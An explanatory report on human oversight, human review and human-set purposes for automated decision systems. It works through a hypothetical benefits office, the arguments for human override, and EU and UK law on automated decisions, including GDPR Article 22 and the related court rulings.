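# Human oversight of automated decisions and human control over the purposes of AI

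## What do human review, human oversight and human-set purposes mean?

Human oversight of automated decisions means people monitoring a computer system that makes decisions, and stepping in to reduce the risks of its use. An automated decision is a conclusion about a person or a situation that a computer system reaches by evaluating data, and which leads to action. For example, a bank's software might refuse a loan, or a hospital's software might move a patient up the waiting list. Such software does not have to use artificial intelligence (AI), since a program that follows a short list of fixed rules can also refuse a loan.

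People make two demands of automated systems. A person must be able to review, change or stop a system's decisions, and people, not the systems, must set the systems' purposes. The phrase "human control" covers both demands, so an organisation that meets one can easily believe it has met the other.

### A benefits office with 10,000 claims a month

A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 claims for housing support each month. A system reads each application, compares the declared income with tax records, and grants or refuses the claim. People are involved in three ways.

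Before the system decides anything, ministers and managers set its purpose. They might want to pay everyone who qualifies within two weeks or to cut overpayments, and the two aims would produce different systems. Once the system is running, a supervisor oversees its performance by tracking changes in the refusal rate, which districts have the most refusals, and how many appeals succeed. Caseworkers review individual claims, such as that of a man whose tax record still shows the salary he lost in March.

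The caseworkers do human review, which means that a person examines a single decision, before or after it takes effect, and can change it. Granting a claim that the system refused is an override. Human oversight is broader and includes the supervisor's work as well as the caseworkers'. Data protection authorities from around the world make a similar distinction in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025), where oversight applies throughout the decision-making process and review is one activity within it. However, they use "review" more narrowly than its everyday sense, to mean a review that happens after the decision and in which the affected person can give their side.

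At least one EU law already treats human oversight and human review as separate duties. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) covers people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Its article on human oversight requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years. The staff who do this need the authority to override decisions, and platforms may not punish them for using it. The next article, on human review, lets a worker ask the platform to review a decision and requires a written reply within two weeks. A platform that answers every such request on time could still miss a pattern across decisions, such as its system suspending couriers in one district twice as often as elsewhere.

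### What oversight consists of

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, gives a working definition of oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. This work is often spread across an organisation. Oversight is effective when it makes harms less likely and less severe.

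Each part of the definition excludes something that an office might otherwise count as oversight.

- *Deliberate* means that the office has given someone the job and trained them for it. A caseworker who happens to spot a run of strange refusals has done the claimants a favour, but the office cannot rely on it happening again.
- *Distributed* means that several people may share the job. A caseworker reads borderline claims, an analyst follows the refusal rate, and a compliance officer checks the whole against the law. Gaube and colleagues sort such jobs into layers, and each job needs a named owner.
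- To *monitor* is to compare what the system does with a benchmark, such as an error threshold or a legal standard. A supervisor who has a screen full of charts and no idea what a bad month would look like is only watching.
- To *intervene* covers more than an override. The supervisor can also halt the system, pass a case upwards, or have the developers retrain or redesign the model. This takes both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to act on it.
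- *Effective* has three increasingly demanding senses. In a handover, a caseworker takes a claim that the system cannot handle. In error detection, the caseworker catches a refusal that looked routine and was wrong. In synergy, caseworkers change the wrong decisions and leave the right ones alone, up to the point where the office does better than either the staff or the system would do alone.

Handover to a person depends on the system's design. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, uses a welfare system as its example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Such a system should alert a person when income records conflict with the declared income, or when a claimant's hardship is undocumented. Without an explicit mechanism for this, the software will decide these unusual cases like any other.

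The definition depends heavily on the word "sufficiently", and nobody has yet specified how much is sufficient. But because the definition ties effectiveness to harm, an organisation chart cannot show that oversight works. The benefits office would have to compare the number of wrong refusals with and without its caseworkers.

Gaube and colleagues also separate a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer consists of the system and any people who use it to do the work. People in the oversight layer watch both the system and its users, including caseworkers.

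### In, on and over the loop

Most writing on the subject uses older terms that describe where a person stands in relation to a "loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three fields, each of which gives the human a different role. In aviation, the human is an operator who must prevent harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises an attack, and in machine learning, the human gives feedback that helps to train a model.

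For decision systems, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish three positions and a typical way for each to fail. Applied to the benefits office, they look like this:

| Position | What the person does | In the benefits office | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each decision | A clerk confirms every claim before the letter goes out | Under pressure of volume, the clerk approves without judging |
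| On the loop | Watches, and steps in on exceptions | A supervisor follows the queue and holds suspicious refusals | Attention fades, or there are too many alerts |
| Over the loop | Sets objectives and checks overall results | The head of the office sets targets and reads monthly figures | Gradual drift and harm to individuals come to light late |

Usage of these labels varies and sometimes conflicts. The second edition of the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, published by Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) in 2020, uses "over the loop" and "on the loop" to mean the same thing. It also uses "out of the loop" for systems whose decisions no person can override. Its example is the ride-hailing company Grab, whose system made over 5,000 trip allocations a minute, far too many for anyone to review one by one. But Grab's staff kept reviewing the model's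 overall performance, which comes close to having a person over the loop as the table defines it.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) recommends dropping the "in the loop" metaphor for most decision systems. It argues that the metaphor made sense for the remotely supervised robots of early automation research, where information ran from sensors to a controller and instructions ran back to the machine's moving parts. Engineers could extend that circuit to include a person. A benefits decision has no such return path, since data come in from many places and a letter goes out. The everyday idiom adds to the confusion, because keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed, without expecting them to do anything. The paper calls the reassuring use of the phrase "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. It suggests asking what effect the human has on the decision,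 and what evidence there is of that effect. This is good advice even for people who keep the vocabulary, which is probably too widespread to abandon.

### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes the human role more exactly, by what happens if the person does nothing. Human involvement is constitutive, or "in the loop", when the process cannot produce an effective decision without it. It is corrective, or "on the loop", when the system produces decisions by default and a person can prevent, change or override them. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a later study of people who oversee AI systems, uses the "loop" terms the same way.

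Suppose the benefits office can configure its software in two ways. In the first, the software sends a refusal letter only after a clerk clicks "approve". In the second, it sends the letter at five o'clock unless the same clerk, looking at the same claim on the same screen, stops it. If the clerk is ill, the first configuration sends no letters and the second sends all of them. An influential scale of automation from 2000 puts the two on neighbouring levels, treating the second as giving the machine slightly more authority, but Baum and Laux think the human role differs in kind.

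The law sometimes requires a human to make a decision, as the platform work directive does for any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

Corrective involvement also differs by timing. A supervisor who can hold a refusal before the letter goes out can still change that claimant's outcome, even if the letters wait for a weekly check. An auditor who reads last month's decisions can improve only how the system handles future claims. A manager can set limits in advance, such as never letting the system refuse a household with children by itself, and revise them based on the results. Baum and Laux call these modes synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory. An appeal doesn't fit neatly into these modes, since it reverses a single decision after it has taken effect, when the claimant may already have missed a rent payment.

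The gate does not always give people more control than the switch, although the PDPC ranks it higher when it describes the human in the loop as keeping full control. Suppose two clerks must click "approve" on all 10,000 claims. Over twenty working days, each clerk handles 250 claims a day, with less than two minutes for each. The screen shows the claimant's name, the system's decision and a button, but no tax record. The clerks' involvement is as constitutive as it could be, because no letter leaves without a clerk. But they cannot tell a wrong refusal from a right one, so the same letters would go out if the office replaced them with a timer.

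That is why Baum and Laux deny that clicking makes someone an overseer. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system consciously and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Data protection law has its own test of whether a person's involvement is meaningful. Even a clerk with more time may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output.

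The EDPS gives two real cases that resemble the invented clerks. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax data with the income welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices from the differences. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but they worked under targets that rewarded volume, and many processed notices without proper review.

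Gates are still useful. A clerk with time, access to the file and permission to say no can stop a bad refusal before it hurts anyone. The same clerk can act as an overseer by reporting that a growing number of people with irregular wages are being refused. Gaube and colleagues allow for this by defining roles instead of individuals, so one person can hold both. Baum and Laux accept it too, but warn that someone who runs a process every day knows it well but may lose the distance needed to criticise it, so a second, independent person should look at the overall pattern. Their claim that oversight is always corrective is partly a proposal about how to use words. Little is lost by calling a careful gatekeeper an overseer, as long as whoever does so checks what the gatekeeper can see and do.

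### Checking decisions and choosing purposes

All these distinctions concern how people check decisions against an existing aim, not where that aim came from. The benefits office can get the checking right and the source of the aim wrong, or the reverse.

Suppose a contractor trains the system on ten years of past decisions, from a period when staff turned down borderline claims to stay within a tight budget. The system learns to do the same. This time the caseworkers are not rushed, but they check each decision against guidance that the office drew from the same files, so every refusal passes. No minister or manager decided that the office should keep rationing support as it did under the old budget. Agreement with past decisions has become a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system is optimized for in place of what people want. The caseworkers cannot catch the problem, because each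 decision is correct by the standard they were told to apply.

Now suppose that parliament debates the purpose openly and settles on paying everyone who qualifies within two weeks. Engineers build the system to do that, and nobody reviews its decisions. A name-matching fault assigns some claimants a stranger's salary. If the fault affects one claim in a hundred, the office wrongly refuses 100 households a month, even though the system's purpose was well chosen.

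Regulators recognise that human review cannot replace the choice of purpose. The Global Privacy Assembly says that oversight will not fix a misapplied system, and that organisations must decide separately whether to use AI in a given setting at all. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises against using a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. The PDPC says a key first step is for an organisation to be clear about its objective, before it decides how closely people should be involved. However, the PDPC means commercial objectives, and it leaves each company to choose its own.

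The established term closest to human-set purposes is "human in command", from guidelines that an EU expert group issued in 2019. Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a law firm's summary, explains the term as people overseeing the system's wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects and deciding on its use. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes the same idea as making humans the ultimate authority over AI systems. But the guidelines list it beside "in the loop" and "on the loop" as another degree of oversight, so readers can easily miss that deciding on a system's use is different from supervising its operation. The term "over the loop" has a similar fault, because it covers both setting objectives and reading monthly figures.

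Overseeing a system and setting its purpose overlap in practice. A rule that the system may never on its own refuse a household with children limits how it pursues its aim, whatever the aim is. The supervisor's figures may also be the first sign that the aim is wrong, for instance if refusals rise while overpayments stay the same. The supervisor can halt the system on that evidence, but the ministers who set the purpose decide whom the housing money is meant to help.

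## Why should a person be able to overrule a machine's decision?

Four arguments support letting a person change an automated decision. Two are about reaching the right answer, since a reviewer may catch the system's errors or learn of circumstances that its data leave out. The other two are about how an institution treats people, so they might hold even if the machine almost never made a mistake. The organisation may owe the person affected a hearing, and a state that uses its power against someone may need an official who can give reasons.

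In the hypothetical benefits office, the system refuses housing support to the man whose tax record still shows the salary he lost in March. He wants a person to look at his claim.

### Getting the decision right

The argument from errors assumes that the system decides some claims wrongly, that a reviewer can recognise many of these wrong decisions, and that the reviewer does not overturn a larger number of correct ones. For instance, a caseworker might notice that the salary on a claimant's file belongs to someone else with the same name.

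*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) describes a similar case, taken from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, failed an automated background check and lost her chance of federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only because one person looked into the result.

Michigan made such mistakes on a much larger scale. From 2013 to 2015, its MiDAS system flagged unemployment claimants for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check. It then took money from the tax refunds and wages of people who had not replied. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites an audit that found 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, while 44% were still wrong when a person had reviewed the case. Huq's essay for the magazine Psyche, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, puts the automated figure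 at roughly 85% of 40,195 claims. The two groups of cases may have differed, so human review may not explain the whole gap.

The argument from circumstances applies even when the system has processed its data correctly. The man's tax record is accurate about last year, but the system has no field for a job lost in March. The argument also assumes that a reviewer can find out about such facts and that the rules allow the reviewer to act on them. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely so heavily on quantifiable data that the decision itself changes. In the benefits office, the question has changed from whether the man can pay his rent to what income his tax record shows.

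*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes three considerations for judging whether a rule leaves enough room for unusual people: individualisation, uncertainty and harm. The man has a strong case on all three. A single yearly figure gives little information about him, it is a poor guide to his present income, and he could lose his home if he is wrongly refused. But everybody is unusual in some way, and Crootof and colleagues warn that reviewers who tailor every decision give up the main fairness benefit of an automated system, which is that it treats like cases alike.

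### Hearings and reasons

The argument for a hearing is that respecting the man means letting him give his own account of his life to someone who can understand it, respond to it and change the outcome. The argument assumes that software cannot do this. Crootof and colleagues separate a strong version, in which a human presence makes a decision more humane in itself, from a weaker one, in which the person matters because of what they do for the claimant. The weaker version is easier to defend, because the strong one implies that a clerk makes a decision more humane even when the clerk can't override the computer.

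The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* links dignity to rank. Power over someone's fate implies a higher position, so some people may take an automated decision about them to mean that machines rank above them. The argument seems less persuasive for a benefits office, where the ministers and managers who installed the software still hold the power.

The premise that only a person can conduct a hearing is also harder to defend now that a chatbot can ask the man what happened in March, read his dismissal letter and correct his income. If a hearing means only that his evidence can alter the result, software can provide one. The argument therefore has to rest on something more, such as the relationship between the two parties. The philosopher John Tasioulas makes an argument of this kind in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), where he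 says that explainability, answerability and reciprocity matter alongside correct outcomes when AI might replace judges. In an interview, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he adds the solidarity that is possible when one human judges another. He does not conclude that machines could never properly replace judges in any context.

The argument from public power would apply even if the man had no wish to be heard. When the state refuses him money he is legally entitled to, it exercises power over him. That power is legitimate only if an official gives reasons for its use that he can understand and challenge, and is accountable for those reasons. Solicitors Journal's *Algorithmic power and the fragility of accountability* similarly says that the rule of law requires visible, contestable and reasoned processes as well as outcomes. In Judicature's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence,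 and the Law*, the British judge Philip Sales treats computing at great speed and scale as a new form of power that the law must find ways to control.

A lawyer can't cross-examine a program as they could an official, but *Beyond Explanation* (2026) points out that programs can be tested in ways that people rarely can. If the system gave the man a score of 0.73 and the threshold was 0.80, his representative could rerun the claim with his current income and see whether the result changed. Tests like this would show which facts produced the refusal, but somebody would still have to judge whether those facts justified it.

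### Nine roles for a human in the loop

The four arguments require different kinds of reviewer. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might want a human in the loop to serve, some more admirable than others. The examples here apply these roles to the benefits office.

| Role | What the person is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixing errors, adjusting for circumstances, countering bias | A caseworker removes a stranger's salary from a file |
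| Resilience | Acting as a backstop when the system fails | A supervisor halts all refusals after a faulty update |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons for the decision | A caseworker explains why the income rule applies |
| Dignitary | Showing respect for the person affected | A caseworker hears the man out before refusing him |
| Accountability | Bearing legal or moral responsibility | A named official signs each refusal |
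| Stand-in | Showing that somebody has done something about automation | The office announces that staff check the system |
| Friction | Slowing the process down | No refusal goes out until a clerk has opened the file |
| Warm body | Preserving a human job | A staffing agreement keeps a clerk on every claim |
| Interface | Helping people to use the system | A clerk enters details for someone without internet access |

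Each role needs different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions must understand how the system reached them, but doesn't need the power to change them. A "liability sponge", who is there to absorb the blame, needs neither that understanding nor the power to change decisions.

A reviewer who is good in one role may be useless in another. Suppose a specialist checks the income calculations behind benefit refusals without ever meeting a claimant. She corrects errors quickly and accurately, but the claimants get no hearing. Her colleague at the front desk listens to a claimant for an hour and clearly explains why he was refused. This may show him respect, but the colleague cannot override the decision, so a wrong refusal stands. A third clerk has to open every file before a refusal goes out. That gives the supervisor time to stop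 a faulty batch, but the delay doesn't help a claimant whose rent is due.

Reviewers can also make a decision look better without improving it. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, though where the data came from mattered far more than who or what decided. Adding a human reviewer might restore some of that legitimacy even if the reviewer made up the explanation afterwards. People also misdescribe the role a human reviewer is there to play. Professionals who want to keep their jobs have an incentive to say that they are needed to catch errors, and this may be true. But if catching errors is the real aim, a better system might do it more cheaply.

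In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what "men are best at" and what "machines are best at", as The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* recounts. Lawmakers who follow such a list tend to respond to each weakness of a machine by adding a person. Crootof and colleagues call this a trap, because combining a human and a machine creates problems of its own.

### The case for a better machine instead

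Huq rejects a general right to a human decision. People design and train every automated system, so such a right can only mean that a person steps in after the machine has classified someone. Huq doubts that this is the best way to help people like Catherine Taylor, and thinks the choice should depend on how many wrong decisions the whole system produces with and without reviewers.

Human review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose the benefits office refuses 3,000 claims a month and 150 of the refusals are wrong. Caseworkers review them all and reverse 100 of the wrong refusals, but they also reverse 4% of the 2,850 right ones, which is 114. The office now has 164 wrong decisions instead of 150. Since right refusals outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if caseworkers are more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a right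 one. These caseworkers are only about 17 times as likely.

The same arithmetic gives the opposite result for a system as bad as MiDAS. If 93 of every 100 accusations are false, deciding each one by coin toss would cancel about 46 false accusations and only three or four true ones.

The count also gives equal weight to a wrong refusal and a wrong payment. If losing housing support wrongly is three times as bad as receiving it wrongly, review in the benefits office reduces the harm from 450 units to 264. Huq objects that wrong payments have victims too, because they use up money that could have gone to someone in need. The objection is fair, but it does not make the two errors equally bad. Much of the dispute about accuracy is about how to weigh these errors.

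Human reviewers are also inconsistent. The US federal sentencing guidelines worked as a simple algorithm that judges had to follow until the Supreme Court gave them more discretion in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. Huq sees this as a warning about adding human judgement to a rule. Crootof and colleagues cite the same discretion as a way for judges to consider mitigating facts that the guidelines leave out. Both can be right, because discretion lets judges respond to unusual cases but also leaves room for bias.

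Review also takes time and money. Reviewing 10,000 claims a month at twenty minutes each takes about 3,300 hours, the work of some 22 full-time caseworkers. Claimants wait longer, including those whom the system would have paid at once.

Appeals are cheaper, but the people with the strongest cases may not be the ones who appeal. The Psyche essay gives the example of the predicted exam grades of 2020. Wealthier families are better placed to challenge a disappointing grade, even one their child deserved. If reviewers wrongly uphold some challenges to deserved grades, errors increase and wealthier pupils gain a bigger advantage.

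Huq also doubts that a reviewer can always use the facts a claimant brings. If the law counts last year's income, the man's job loss is irrelevant and a caseworker must refuse him too. If the law counts current income, the office is using the wrong data and should correct it for everybody. A human hearing can also be undignified, because the man may have to discuss his failures with a powerful stranger who takes a dislike to him. He would avoid this if a machine decided. Officials already make many decisions without giving reasons, and designers build their reasons into a system in advance.

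Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one. He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians, who call a system calibrated when events it rates as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. For Huq, the system must also not rely on flawed training data, must meet the standards of its industry, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. The Psyche essay proposes enforcing this right mainly through compulsory audits or an ombudsman instead of individual lawsuits.

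This is a strong case against sending every decision to a person, but a weaker one against appeals. On Huq's view, the main question about Taylor is whether the system that classified her was flawed, not whether it got her case wrong. But housing law promises support to people who qualify, including those whom a good system misclassifies. An audit next year would not help the man pay this month's rent. Designers' reasons are also too general to answer him, since they can explain why income matters but not why the office ignored his dismissal letter. Huq also accepts that machines should not make decisions that call for moral judgement. If the law makes an exception for severe hardship, a person would therefore have to decide which hardships are severe.

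### Judges who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend human judgement on grounds other than accuracy. They argue that people who judge others in a democracy should be open to judgement themselves. A juror, for example, could in principle one day be the defendant. Knowing this should affect how jurors use their power, and the possibility of changing places makes the verdict an act of self-government.

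Their article's main example is the criminal jury, but a review in the online law journal Jotwell also mentions agency directors and commissioners, whose work is closer to that of the benefits office. A caseworker could lose her job next year and need housing support under the rules she now applies, whereas the software will never need a home, however accurate it becomes.

One objection is that the reversal may be only theoretical, because a well-paid official may never need to claim benefits. Another is that citizens already judge themselves through the laws their representatives pass, and that the software merely applies those laws. This second objection works well when the software only adds up income and compares the total with a limit, but less well when someone must decide whether the man is lying, because no legislature has settled that in advance.

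### If the machine is more accurate

If the system alone makes fewer wrong decisions than caseworkers would on the same claims, the argument from errors is much weaker. Less accurate reviewers could still help by being right when they disagree with the system, but an office cannot assume they will be. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of over a hundred studies in which adding people to an AI that outperformed them lowered performance overall. Unless an office can show that its own reviewers do better than this, the argument from errors supports audits, but not review of every case or appeal.

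The argument from circumstances still holds when a system performs very well on average, because the system can lack the one fact that matters in the man's case. He knows that fact, but a caseworker who routinely rereads the same file will not learn it, so the argument supports letting him appeal rather than having a person review every case. If the fact only changes a number, such as his income, he could correct it through an online form without a person's involvement. He needs a human appeal when someone must judge what the fact means.

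If the argument for a hearing rests on the relationship between the people involved, it holds however accurate the machine is. Most claimants who receive their money do not want a hearing, and some who are refused would rather not face an official, so claimants should be able to choose. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest an AI decision before a person, a right to opt out of AI decisions, and a right to exclude machines from certain decisions. The argument for a hearing supports the right to contest, and perhaps the right to opt out, which a University of Oxford proposal would grant when important issues are at stake.

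The argument from public power also still holds. It requires an official who can give reasons for any refusal that a claimant challenges, which again means appeal. The official need not read every claim beforehand, but the office must tell people enough to make a challenge. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, notes that people may not know that AI influenced a decision about them, and that a general account of the system may not explain what happened in their own case.

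Only the argument from role-reversible judgement supports involving a person in every case, and it applies only to decisions that pass judgement on someone. Finding that a claimant committed fraud is such a decision, unlike calculating housing support from income. After a class action over MiDAS, Michigan committed to involving a person in every fraud determination. This rule would have been right even if the software had been much better.

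## When does the law give people a right to human review?

In data protection law, people gain a right to human review mainly when a computer has made an important decision about them without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful if a person with the knowledge, time and authority to change the outcome considers the case before the decision takes effect. If a caseworker did this for the man whose housing claim failed, data protection law does not entitle him to another review, although benefits law may give him an ordinary appeal. The EU and the UK both make this distinction, but the EU prohibits important solely automated decisions, with exceptions, while the UK has allowed most of them, with safeguards, since 5 February 2026.

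### From a French law of 1978 to the GDPR

France's data law of January 1978 already contained the rule in outline. It barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Public authorities and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. People could also learn and dispute the reasoning behind an automated result used against them.

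The EU's 1995 data protection directive extended a version of this rule to all member states. It covered decisions that significantly affected someone and were based solely on automated evaluation of personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work. It made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. As a safeguard for contracts, it suggested that the person should be able to put their point of view, but it did not specify that a human had to hear it.

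The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018. Its Article 22 added an exception for explicit consent, a stricter rule for sensitive data and an express right to human intervention.

### How Article 22 works

Article 22 applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing the man housing support has a legal effect because it determines whether he receives a public benefit. Further examples, from the GDPR's preamble, are recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

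If all three conditions hold, the controller, meaning the organisation that determines why and how personal data are used, may not make the decision that way unless one of three exceptions applies:

- *Contract.* The automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller.
- *Law.* EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
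- *Consent.* The person has explicitly agreed.

The exceptions are narrower for sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or religion. The controller then needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

A controller that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since interpreted that exception as requiring the same three rights.

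Human *intervention* in this sense differs from meaningful human *involvement*, which happens before a decision takes effect and means that Article 22 does not apply. Intervention usually happens afterwards, when the person affected asks for it.

The benefits office would have to rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. The man has no contract with the office, and he can hardly consent freely when he needs the money for rent. Parliament would therefore have to authorise the office to refuse claims automatically, which would require it to consider the safeguards in public.

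Much of the argument about the contract exception is over what "necessary" means. European data protection authorities interpreted the word strictly in guidelines they adopted in 2018, so a controller cannot use the exception merely because automation is convenient if a less intrusive method is available. They accepted, though, that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to produce a shortlist.

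Because involving a person lifts Article 22's prohibition, organisations have a reason to add a human reviewer even if that person cannot change the decision. Two groups of court cases have dealt with ways round the rule: splitting a decision between two companies, and adding reviewers who make no real difference.

### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells the results to lenders. A woman called OQ in the court papers asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score after a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

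If only the lender had made a decision, OQ could not have obtained an explanation of the score from either company. The lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain a decision it had not made. The Court of Justice prevented this outcome in December 2023, in case C-634/21, by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court also settled an older dispute by holding that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

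The Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, but it did not put a number on "draws strongly". Suppose one lender refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another has staff read the applicants' payslips and lends to 40 of every 100. The first clearly draws strongly on the score, and the second probably does not. So SCHUFA's legal position depends on how lenders use its scores, which it may find hard to monitor. But the alternative reading would have been worse, because any company could have avoided Article 22 by buying its scores from someone else.

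The ruling concerned contracts, but the same reasoning could apply to a contractor that sends fraud scores to a benefits office. Caseworkers who almost always follow the scores would be in much the same position as the first lender.

### What the person can find out

People can't contest a decision effectively if they don't know what produced it. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a contract for ten euros a month because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which ran the check, declined to explain it fully, citing trade secrets.

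The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. A company might instead show how much the result would have changed with different personal data. The man in the benefits office, for example, might learn that the system would have granted his claim if it had used his current income. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

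The right to an explanation comes from Article 15 of the GDPR, on access to personal data, and it makes the right to contest a decision under Article 22 more useful. But a customer may learn from an explanation exactly why she failed a credit check without learning whether the check predicts anything.

### Two reviewers who did not count

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether human involvement was only token in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some of the drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that staff on a specialist risk team in Kraków investigated these signs, and that two of them had to agree before the company closed an account. A lower court had accepted this as sufficient human involvement in 2021.

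The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic. Uber had given too little evidence of the employees' qualifications and knowledge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deciding. In the Ola case, the court also treated automated deductions from drivers' earnings as decisions that Ola had to explain.

The court looked for evidence of what the reviewers knew and did, and expected the company to supply it, even though two reviewers who must agree are, on paper, a stronger check than one. An organisation that wants to rely on human involvement therefore needs records from the time of the decision, because a description of its procedure may not persuade a court. The rulings bind only the parties, and courts in other member states may weigh similar evidence differently.

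### Will the EU loosen Article 22?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the aim as moving away from a general ban and making automated decisions easier. The main practical change would have let a company call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if its staff could make the same decision.

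The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, first rejected the change. A compromise text from February 2026 left Article 22 as it was, which EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By April, part of the change had returned. The Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a text that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions. But a recital, which guides how courts read a law, would make clear that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could be made without automation.

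*Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), an industry letter in the German parliament's lobbying register, criticizes the April version of Article 22 for being practically the same as the current one. Its structure is, but the recital could matter a good deal to a bank. At present, a regulator can object that the bank's loan officers could decide applications themselves. Under the recital, that objection alone would no longer rule out the contract exception, although the bank would still have to offer human intervention afterwards.

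Member states agreed their negotiating mandate, document ST 14756/26, on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports changes concerning personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes much the same changes, and neither account mentions Article 22. The prohibition most likely survives in the mandate, perhaps with April's easier contract test, but its exact wording can't be determined from these accounts.

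The mandate does not change the law, so Article 22 and the Court's rulings on it apply in full until a new law takes effect. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, and the European Parliament is expected to agree its own position in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), a report by the German news site netzpolitik.org. Talks between the institutions can begin only after that. In June, a draft report from two parliamentary committees largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

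### The UK's permission with safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR's Article 22 when it left the EU, and then replaced it. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* substitutes four new articles, 22A to 22D. An organisation no longer has to find an exception before it automates a significant decision. It needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data, and it must provide four safeguards. These are measures that:

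- give the person information about the decision
- let the person make representations about it
- let the person obtain human intervention
- let the person contest it.

One of the two remaining restrictions applies when a decision rests even partly on sensitive data. The organisation then needs the person's explicit consent to all the data processing behind the decision. Without that consent, there must be a substantial public interest, and the decision must be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. If the housing support form asks about disability and the system uses the answer, the benefits office must meet one of these conditions as well as provide the four safeguards, even if income decided the man's claim.

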